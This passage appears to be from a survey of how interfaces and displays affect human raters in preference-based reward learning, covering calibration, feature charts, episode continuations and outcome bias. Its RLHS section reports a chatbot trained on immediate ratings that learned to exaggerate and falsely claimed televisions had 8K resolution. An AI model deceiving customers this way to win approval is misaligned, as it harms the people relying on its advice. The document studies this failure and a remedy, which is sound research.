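The researchers tested calibration on seven people, using a grid whose cells had four colors, each worth a certain number of points. For each of five assigned reward functions, the participants compared five pairs of trajectories and steered an agent across the grid five times. During the comparisons, the screen showed the points for each color and how many steps each trajectory took on it, but participants had to work out the total. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth.

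Calibration improved the learned reward when people steered the agent (p = 0.02). Steering was difficult because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding if they didn't press a key. Calibration did not significantly improve the reward learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), because people already answered those almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because β also affected its estimate of how informative each question would be. These tests used 35 results, five from each person, so they probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

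Calibration may be more useful for comparisons in a harder task. In the delivery game, even raters who saw the scores matched the partial return model in only about 75% of their answers.

The calibration screen should look like the one raters will use later. Suppose a rater picks the trajectory with the higher return 95% of the time when the screen shows returns and 75% of the time when it doesn't. Calibrating with the returns visible would give a β of 1.47 instead of 0.55. If the real task doesn't show returns, the algorithm will overestimate the rater's reliability, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

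Calibration also assumes that people are as reliable with an assigned reward as with their own values. Someone who has to remember the penalty for a brick road might make more mistakes than when judging something they actually dislike. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt an assigned reward may be difficult. Reliability may also vary from one reward function to another. In simulations of people steering an agent, β stayed about the same across reward functions for short-sighted people, and calibration helped. It varied more for people who were too optimistic about what would happen, and calibration did not help with them.

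Metz and colleagues took up the idea in 2023 and proposed calibrating raters throughout a session, because a single test at the start might not be enough. Their software could mix in examples with a known reward, or ask for feedback on the same examples again to check consistency. They also suggested estimating how β depends on the task, the kind of feedback and the stage of training, though they considered it generally infeasible to separate all these effects. They hadn't yet tested these proposals. Repeating a pair doesn't require a known reward, but a rater who always copied the same wrong number would appear perfectly consistent.

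## Showing raters features and key moments of a trajectory

A designer without a reward function can still show raters facts about each trajectory, such as how often a robot arm bumped into something. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built an interface for this in *FARPLS*, after studying how people compare robot videos without help. In the study, twelve people, most with little knowledge of robotics, judged 36 pairs of videos in which an arm moved a can from a table to a bin. They then watched a recording of their session and explained their choices.

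Many participants had started choosing before they knew what to look for. One treated knocking over the can as a serious fault because he assumed the arm couldn't pick it up again, but changed his mind when he saw it do so. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long the paths usually were. One participant didn't notice a can hitting the table. Power use and contact force aren't visible on video, but participants said they would consider them if they had the information.

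If raters overlook a feature, an algorithm can't learn from their answers how much they would care about it. More data won't necessarily reveal the problem. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing methods for filtering out errors had difficulty detecting simulated errors that depend on particular features.

### Replay buttons and charts

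Lyu and colleagues compiled 11 features that people care about, including collisions, speed, smoothness and power use. Their interface has buttons that replay key moments in a loop: each collision, the pick-up, the release, the can's highest point and its closest approach to the table's edge.

For each trajectory, the software also finds the feature that is the most standard deviations from the average. A chart shows how that feature varies across the whole collection and marks the values for the two trajectories. For example, if an arm's path is 2.5 standard deviations longer than average and no other feature is as unusual, the rater sees a chart of path lengths.

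The researchers also changed the software to start with pairs of clearly different trajectories, so that raters would quickly see the range of behavior, and to repeat an earlier pair from time to time. Raters then saw a message praising their care if they gave the same answer again, or suggesting a break if they didn't.

The researchers tested the interface with 42 new participants, divided into two equal groups. Everyone judged 105 distinct pairs and 10 repeats. The control group saw only the videos and a progress bar, with the pairs in random order. Ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

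| Measure | Control group | New interface | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.0046 |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | 0.0017 |
| Mental load | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in own answers | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Easy to establish criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.025 |
| Feeling of overlooking details | 4.00 | 3.90 | 0.89 |

The significant p-values are one-sided. A two-sided test would roughly double them, which still leaves strong evidence of a difference in consistency.

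Raters who used the new interface repeated their answer on about nine pairs out of ten instead of eight. If slips are independent and equally likely on every answer, about 6% of answers were slips instead of 12%. But each pair took 16 seconds instead of 12, so a fixed amount of rater time would yield 28% fewer answers.

Raters didn't find the extra information very distracting (2.76) or overwhelming (3.10). They were more divided about whether it kept them from observing other details in the videos (3.86 on average). This may be a drawback, since the interface was designed to stop people from overlooking things.

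People are poor judges of what they overlook. The two groups felt about equally likely to have missed details, yet in interviews, 18 of the 21 people in the control group said they hadn't noticed power use, 14 hadn't noticed contact force and 8 hadn't noticed the can's orientation. All 21 had noticed collisions. The other group, whose interface included all 11 features, reported noticing every one.

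### What the gain in consistency shows

Lyu and colleagues didn't test the parts of the interface separately, so nobody knows how much the buttons and charts contributed. The messages may have made raters more careful by revealing that the software was checking their answers.

The order of the pairs could also have raised the score. The software chose repeats at random from the pairs a rater had already judged, so the first 15 pairs were eligible every time. If every eligible pair was equally likely to be chosen, about 3.5 of the 10 repeats would come from those 15 pairs, although they were 14% of all pairs. With the new interface, the early pairs included trajectories chosen for being clearly different, so more of the repeats may have been easy.

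Other research suggests that displays like these can help on their own. In *ATLAS* (2026), people marked where each of a robot's actions began and ended. Charts of the robot's sensor readings slowed them down but brought their labels closer to those of experts. In *VARP* (2025), the rater was an AI model that judged images of each trajectory's end state. On pairs with nearly identical end states, drawing the robot's path on the image raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 84%.

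Raters can also become more consistent without their answers conforming to a preference model. For example, a rater who always chooses the faster trajectory is perfectly consistent, even if partial return and regret both favor the slower one.

The researchers didn't train a reward model, because they thought they had too few participants and answers. But each group gave about 2,200 answers on distinct pairs, more than many experiments on learned rewards have used. A bigger obstacle is that raters followed their own standards, so there was no true reward to compare a learned one with. The answers also covered only 30 trajectories, all of which ended with the can in place.

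### Choosing features presupposes part of the reward

A designer has to choose which features to show raters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer only has to guess which weights are not zero, whereas calculating a score requires every weight. If a display for the delivery van lists only moves and coins, raters may not notice a flooded street.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a preference model that can express this effect. It multiplies the weight of each feature by the attention that the rater pays to it:

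*f* = Σ [ attention × weight × amount of the feature ], summed over the features

An algorithm that assumes raters attend equally to every feature will learn each feature's weight multiplied by the attention it gets. Suppose a rater gives a flood a weight of −4 but only a quarter of the attention that other features get. The algorithm then learns −1. A display that draws as much attention to the flood as to the other features would correct this, but if it also halves the attention given to coins, the learned value of a coin falls by half.

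In this model, attention can't reverse a rater's preference or create one where the rater had none, but copying a wrong score can do both. Choosing features therefore requires assuming less about the reward than calculating a score does. Real raters may also take the presence of a chart as a hint that its subject matters, which the model leaves out. One person who used Lyu's interface said he would turn to features like power use when his main criteria didn't separate two trajectories. He may have cared about power all along, or he may have got the idea from the interface.

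Lyu's charts show whatever is most unusual to avoid judging importance directly, but an unusual feature isn't necessarily important. An arm might use far more power than average while carrying the can slightly closer than average to the table's edge. The chart would show the power use, although the risk of a fall may matter more. If most of the recorded trajectories pass dangerously close to the edge, the charts are unlikely to draw attention to the danger.

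The same issue arises with text. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) split chatbot answers into separate claims and dimmed those that software rated as less relevant to the conversation. Among 160 participants, agreement with the majority choice in an existing dataset rose by about 5%, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer. Raters could still read the dimmed claims, but the software determined which claims stood out.

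Raters could choose the features themselves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people describe in their own words the qualities they want to judge, then say which video is better on each. Collecting these judgments was about 1.85 times faster than collecting single preferences, because people could give several after watching one pair. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also uses what people choose to mention as evidence of what matters to them. These methods reduce the designer's influence, but people can't name a feature they haven't noticed, and most of Lyu's control group hadn't noticed power use.

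### Naming a feature improved the learned reward

Merker and colleagues measured how naming a feature on the screen affects the learned reward. Twelve people helped teach a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The researchers told them to favor keeping the mug upright, low over the table, and away from a laptop and a person.

Before the comparisons, the algorithm had learned from demonstrations by a simulated teacher who ignored one of these goals. In two of the four conditions, a message told participants which feature the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked them to focus on it. The researchers also varied whether the algorithm kept or reset its mistaken belief about the neglected feature. Every participant judged 10 pairs for each of two tasks in each of the four conditions.

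The message led to better learned rewards, meaning that the trajectories they favored scored higher under the true reward (p < 0.001). The message alone helped about as much as the fresh start alone, and the two together helped most. The test counted each person once, not each answer, so it avoids the weakness of the significance tests in the experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Participants also found the comparisons easier, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

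Some of the improvement may come from how the algorithm in Merker's method chooses pairs and interprets answers, as well as from better answers. It does both on the assumption that anyone who reads the message ignores every feature except the one it names. The researchers also knew which feature the teacher had neglected and that it mattered, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm naming a wrong feature would do.

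In simulations, naming the right feature can still make the learned rewards worse. Simulated raters who followed the message judged only by the named feature. Without the fresh start, the learned rewards ended up worse than with no message. With the fresh start, they improved quickly, but they later got worse again when the teacher had neglected only one feature. If raters judge only by distance from the laptop, the algorithm can't learn from their answers how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. The algorithm also limits the overall size of the weights, so the other weights shrink as the laptop's grows.

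Two participants described a similar problem. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and the other preferred to balance them without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the algorithm becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this with people.

Outside an experiment, software would have to work out which feature to name. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. But people also let a feature vary when they don't care about it, so the researchers use a language model to filter out features that seem irrelevant to the task, which means guessing that those features have zero weight in the reward function.

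### Maps of the whole range of behavior

Lyu's charts show where one trajectory lies within the whole collection. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives raters a map of all the behaviors sampled in a round. A circular chart arranges similar behaviors into groups. The rater selects two groups, watches their videos and says which group is better, and the software turns the answer into several pairwise comparisons. Lines on the chart show earlier choices and suggest new ones. The researchers left out the predicted rewards to avoid influencing raters.

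Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this tool and an ordinary pairwise screen for 21 minutes each to train a hopping robot. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with the map, but a single judgment about two groups could generate several comparisons, so the gain in independent information was smaller. The error rate was 10.8% with the map and 12.8% with the pairwise screen. The robots earned an average true reward of 1,043 with the map and 648 with the pairwise screen, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with so few people. Participants found the map more useful but harder to use.

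In simulations of six tasks, the map raised the final reward by 69.34% on a normalized scale. But the simulated rater who used the map chose groups by their true average rewards, while the pairwise rater relied on the algorithm's suggestions. The first choice assumes that people exploring a map can recognize the full range from bad to good behavior. When both methods were limited to the same number of comparisons, the map's advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

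A map also depends on a judgment about which behaviors are alike. Kompatscher's software groups them by how the robot's state, such as its joint angles and positions, changes over time. If a rater cares about a detail that barely affects these measurements, good and bad behavior may end up in the same group and receive the same answer, unless the rater notices and moves some videos.

An earlier tool based this judgment partly on the learned reward. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) placed images of a robot close together on a map if they looked alike or if the current reward model processed them similarly. In tests that mostly used simulated raters, the method needed as little as a seventh of the rater time required to compare single images. Raters never saw a predicted reward, but the reward model influenced which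 images they judged together. If the model hadn't yet learned to distinguish a harmless position from a dangerous one, the map could place them side by side, and a rater who selected the whole group would confirm the mistake.

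## Showing raters what happened next

Raters can use charts and replay buttons to see what is in a clip, but the consequences of an agent's behavior often come after the clip ends. If the last frame shows a van heading toward a sheep, the rater has to guess whether the van will turn in time. A designer who doesn't know the reward function can still remove the guesswork by showing the rest of the episode, from a recording or a simulator.

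### Running both clips to the end

When actions have certain results, the formula for regret becomes simpler for a whole episode, because V*(end) is 0 and the partial return is the total reward:

regret of a whole episode = V*(start) − total reward

If two episodes start in the same state and one earns 2 more points, it also has exactly 2 points less regret, so the two preference models make identical predictions.

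The pair with the coin illustrates this. Suppose that after each clip, the van takes the best route to the destination.

| What the rater sees | Segment A (onto the coin twice) | Segment B (three moves toward the destination) | Chance of preferring B under partial return | Chance of preferring B under regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves | Reward −1, regret 2 | Reward −3, regret 0 | 12% | 88% |
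| Whole episode | Reward 44 in nine moves, regret 2 | Reward 46 in five moves, regret 0 | 88% | 88% |

Raters don't need to see any of these numbers. A rater who adds up rewards and one who looks for mistakes will now tend to choose the same path, so the designer doesn't have to know which kind of rater they have.

Comparing whole episodes can also reveal a constant error in the rewards, because episodes often differ in length. If the algorithm overestimates the reward for every step by 2, the totals in this example become 62 and 56, and raters choosing B is strong evidence that the estimates are wrong.

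Without a reward function, however, nobody can compute the best route, so the simulator has to let the agent's current policy finish the episode. The two preference models still give the same result, but the rater is now judging everything the agent did. Suppose the van in segment B wanders for ten extra moves before it delivers. Its total falls to 36, and a sensible rater will choose A, although B began better. The algorithm must therefore treat the whole episode as the segment the rater judged. If it applies the rater's choice only to the first three moves, it will learn that driving toward the destination is bad.

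Whole episodes also take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only a few seconds to compare two short clips. A rater who compares two episodes of several minutes each still gives only one answer, which doesn't show which of the agent's many moves were good.

### What raters guess about the agent

Raters who don't see the rest of an episode seem to fill it in partly from what they believe about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car, randomly assigning people to three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no introductory video.

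Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same amount of time, but the car drove more cautiously in one and faster in the other, in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake during or after the clip. The instructions described the answers as a way to improve the car, so that people would think about what it might do after training.

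Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed 8 of these to leave 46 in each of the three groups. They averaged only the answers that each person felt extremely confident about. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe driving did (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

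The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of the two video groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious of the two about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The test counted each person only once.

People's comments also made the car sound less safe after the crash video, as rated by a language model. This suggests that a short video can shift people's beliefs about an agent. But a crash may also remind people how much they dislike crashes, and this change in their values would affect their answers in the same way.

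Dandekar and colleagues also theorized that raters should ideally base their beliefs on the best policy that training could produce from the available pairs, even though that policy may be far from perfect. They tested this in a simulated grid with a reward of 200 at the goal and −200 at the cliffs. The agent made some moves at random, and simulated raters assumed a rate of random moves when judging its behavior. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

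| Agent's rate of random moves | Raters assume no random moves | Raters assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Raters who assumed the agent never made mistakes taught agents that made more mistakes to walk too close to the cliffs. But at an error rate of 10%, this false assumption led to better results than the accurate one.

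The researchers suggest telling raters about the agent's known limitations or occasionally showing them its latest behavior. Showing how each episode continues would give raters similar information about every pair. But if the continuation comes from an early policy that still falls off cliffs, raters may reject a short road that the trained agent could use safely. Ideally, the continuation would come from an agent about as capable as the one training will produce, but no such agent is available yet.

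### Letting the algorithm learn the guess

The designer could also leave the clips short and have the algorithm allow for the guess, as in the model that Marklund and Van Roy propose:

score of a clip = partial return + the rater's estimate of the reward that will follow

Marklund and Van Roy prove that fitting the rewards and the estimates together can separate what raters want from what they believe. Their theorem assumes that some reward function describes which complete futures the rater prefers. It also assumes that the rater imagines every clip continuing according to the same rules, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The imagined rules can be wrong, but where a clip ends must not permanently affect the imagined future. With enough answers, if a reward function and a set of estimates together fit the rater's preferences,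 that reward function ranks complete futures as the rater does.

When two clips end in the same place, the rater expects the same thing to happen after both, so their estimates of what happens next cancel and only the rewards within the clips can affect the choice. Comparisons between clips that end in different places then provide information about those estimates.

The researchers tested the method on a 25-cell grid with two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the real layout, and the other believed the grid wrapped around, like the rater in the treasure example. The raters gave different answers, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 answers to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range, whereas no group in the display experiment gave more than about 2,500.

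Learning slowed when the researchers multiplied the raters' estimates of the future by 2, 4 or 8, because the rewards then had less influence on the answers. Using only pairs of clips with the same end state made learning faster. A designer can select such pairs without extending any clips, but raters then never compare good and bad end positions directly.

If the algorithm ignores the guess, it can fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example, which we can describe with a van. The van waits at a depot, where a job comes up once every 15 steps on average. To do the job, it has to pass a toll gate, which costs 1. It earns 20 for the delivery and returns to the depot. If it takes every job, it earns about 1.1 per step on average.

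Suppose that raters compare single moves and value each resulting state by what they correctly expect to follow. They like to see the van at the toll gate because a delivery comes next. An algorithm that assumes partial return and gives each state a fixed reward learns these expectations as rewards. With the depot set to 0, the toll gate gets about 16.8 and the delivery about 18.9. Under these learned rewards, the van gets about 16.8 per step by staying at the toll gate, but only about 2.1 per step by making deliveries. It therefore stays at the toll gate forever, where its true reward is -1 at every step, the worst possible result.

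Learned advantages don't cause this problem, because staying at the toll gate when the van could make a delivery has a negative advantage. Longer clips help only partly, because the algorithm then learns a mixture of rewards and expectations. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture can cause the problem if the final reward is large and the agent can rarely earn it. If the task ends, showing raters both episodes to the end leaves them nothing to expect.

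### Simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice

A chatbot's advice often has consequences that its raters never see. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025; *Findings of ACL 2026*) studied chatbots that advise customers. If customers rate the advice immediately, their ratings depend on how well they expect their purchase to turn out. The chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, so training on the ratings rewards exaggeration.

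Hindsight simulation delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. After the conversation, a real or simulated customer makes a decision, and a language model serving as a world model simulates what happens next. The evaluator then rates the chatbot's advice. The world model's prompt leaves out the conversation, so the chatbot's flattering descriptions can't improve the simulated outcome.

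The theoretical result concerns how much of the future the evaluator has to see. It assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits, that each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and that evaluators choose according to the logistic formula. If they see N steps of consequences, the part they don't see can change the difference between two outcomes by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

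If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 points with no steps of hindsight, 1.1 points with 20 steps and 0.05 points with 50. With more hindsight, the answers get closer to those of someone who has seen the entire future. The calculation applies to the advice's real consequences, so it doesn't limit the harm from a simulator that predicts the wrong ones.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, the chatbot had the prices and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Some features could be unspecified. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and prefer the cheapest one that had it.

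The researchers scored each decision from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if a shopper paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438, the score was 0.77.

The AI model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the consequences and gave the feedback used for training. To check how well it stood in for people, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The AI's preference matched the majority's in all ten, but that is too few scenarios to rule out frequent disagreement. A model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it ten times in a row.

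When trained on immediate feedback, the marketplace chatbot learned to please customers in ways that harmed them. In one version of the training, its satisfaction ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' decisions scored −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction averaged 0.41, but the decisions scored 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

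### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested the marketplace chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase had the feature, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

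| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a designer relying on them would have had no reason to choose one chatbot over the other. The differences in the second rating, the decision score and regret were all statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Each person took part only once, so the answers were independent, though they all came from the same ten scenarios.

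This is good evidence that people judge advice differently once they know its result, and that feedback given with hindsight can train a more useful chatbot. But the AI model gave all the training feedback, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when people give it. The task was also unusually easy to judge in hindsight. The customer had stated the requirement, so learning that a television lacked 8K resolution almost settled whether the purchase was good. Mixed outcomes are harder to judge. For example, a student who learns that a course led to a job interview but took up every weekend still has to decide how much each matters.

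### When the simulation is wrong

To test how much simulation quality mattered, Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the much smaller model they were training as the chatbot. The smaller model simulated results less accurately, and the average decision score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

The researchers argue that the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. This means the chatbot can't talk its way to a better simulated outcome for a given purchase, but it can still influence which purchase the customer makes. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats every television with an unspecified resolution as 8K. The evaluator will then see happy customers whenever the chatbot recommends one of these televisions, and training will reward the recommendation.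 Random errors mostly add noise, but errors that consistently favor some options can teach the chatbot to recommend those options.

Evaluators can also see consequences that are accurate but incomplete. In one failure the paper reports, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer's dishwasher had adjustable racks, so the result looked good. The evaluator would have needed to see what would have happened with the other dishwasher to notice the problem.

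### When a bad decision has a good outcome

Showing raters an outcome can mislead them when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100. The expected winnings are 0.1, so buying a ticket loses 0.9 on average. Not buying loses nothing, so the regret of buying is 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. The return, however, is +99 if the ticket wins and −1 if it loses.

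If a rater compares a winner with someone who didn't play, the partial return model predicts that the rater will almost certainly choose the winner, while the regret model predicts only a 29% chance of that choice. Their predictions no longer match because the return includes luck, even though both people started in the same state and the rater has seen everything to the end.

A rater who prefers the winner may be right, since winning 99 is better than winning nothing. An algorithm that assumes partial return can learn this and account for the odds separately when it trains the agent. But an algorithm that assumes regret will wrongly infer that buying the ticket was a good decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. In their own lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying a ticket is a poor choice.

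Showing raters several possible continuations gives them a better idea of the odds, but conveying the odds of rare outcomes takes many continuations. Suppose the prize is 2,000 instead of 100, so that buying gains 1 on average. If the software plays 100 continuations, there is a 90% chance that none of them wins, in which case raters would reject a good gamble. If the designer knows the odds, the display could state them instead.

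People tend to judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read descriptions of medical decisions, such as whether to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the same decisions 0.70 points higher on average when things turned out well. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

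The researchers also tried simple bets, in which raters couldn't suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The outcome of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. People rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, when raters compare two complete episodes, a lucky result in one may make a sound decision in the other look worse.

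A larger, preregistered replication confirmed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk the heart operation case. Each person saw only one outcome. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when a doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

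Most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it shouldn't, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Asking raters to ignore luck may therefore not be enough. Neither study included people who saw no outcome, so neither measures how much showing the outcome changes judgments.

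Outcomes can also be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result makes it more likely that the risk was high. Raters who watch a robot carry a glass along the edge of a table usually don't know how likely the glass is to fall. If it falls, they learn something about the risk. Raters are biased if they let the result count even when they know the odds.

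### Asking about decisions when tunnels are random

The main study also tested whether a question could direct raters' attention to decisions or to outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters one comes out of another, chosen at random, at no cost. Entering is a good decision when the destination is far away and a bad one when it is close.

Suppose a tunnel has two exits, one two moves from the destination and the other twelve. If the van drives straight to the destination afterward, the exits are worth 49 and 39, or 44 on average. Driving from eight moves away is worth only 43, so a van at that distance should enter the tunnel. Its regret is 0 wherever it comes out, but its change in expected return is +5 at the near exit and −5 at the far one.

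There were three groups of ten raters. One group answered the control question from the earlier wording experiment, and another answered that experiment's question about decision-making. The third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This question was meant to favor change in expected return by directing raters' attention to where the van ended up as well as what it had earned.

Neither question significantly affected conformity to its target model. Both lowered the loss slightly, but the question about decision-making also lowered the share of answers that matched regret. The third group's answers moved significantly toward regret (p < 0.05), which wasn't intended. Perhaps some raters took "to start with" to mean choosing a path before knowing where the tunnel would lead, which is a question about the decision.

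The learned rewards were also inconsistent. The question about where to start led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question when the algorithm assumed that preferences reflect change in expected return. The question about decision-making helped only with larger training sets when the algorithm assumed that they reflect regret. With ten raters per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little reason to rely on wording alone to separate skill from luck.

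### Test results and end states of language-model agents

Judges of coding agents can often see what happens next by running the agent's program. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how much this helps AI judges. The researchers collected people's preferences about 6,858 pairs of applications, such as websites and games. Judges that could click through the applications predicted these preferences correctly 69.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for judges that couldn't. Clicking through the applications also made judges better at checking whether an application met its requirements, from 77.0% to 81.6%. Higher-quality interactions improved both results.

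People may also need more than a record of the end state. For *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that repeatedly update web applications, engineers judged 300 test runs from screenshots and a list of recorded actions. In 39 of the runs (13%), the screenshots weren't enough, and the engineers had to open the application.

The engineers saw the screenshots and actions, but not the verdict of the automatic evaluator they were checking. On tests of how parts of an application worked together, the evaluator's average score was 0.77 and the engineers' was 0.72. If the engineers had seen its verdict, they might have copied its more lenient scores, just as raters can copy a displayed reward.

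A sound program can also fail through bad luck if the system that runs it lacks something it needs. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), an AI judge compares two programs using their code, output and screenshots. Its instructions are to disregard failures caused by the test system's limits and inspect the code instead.

*AgentLens* (2026) has AI judges score whether a coding agent solved the task separately from whether it followed instructions, used its tools properly and avoided problems along the way. An agent that ignores the user's instructions but still produces a working program can then get a high score for the result and a low one for its conduct. If the judges were asked only which agent did better, they would have to weigh results against conduct, and their answer alone wouldn't show how they had done so.
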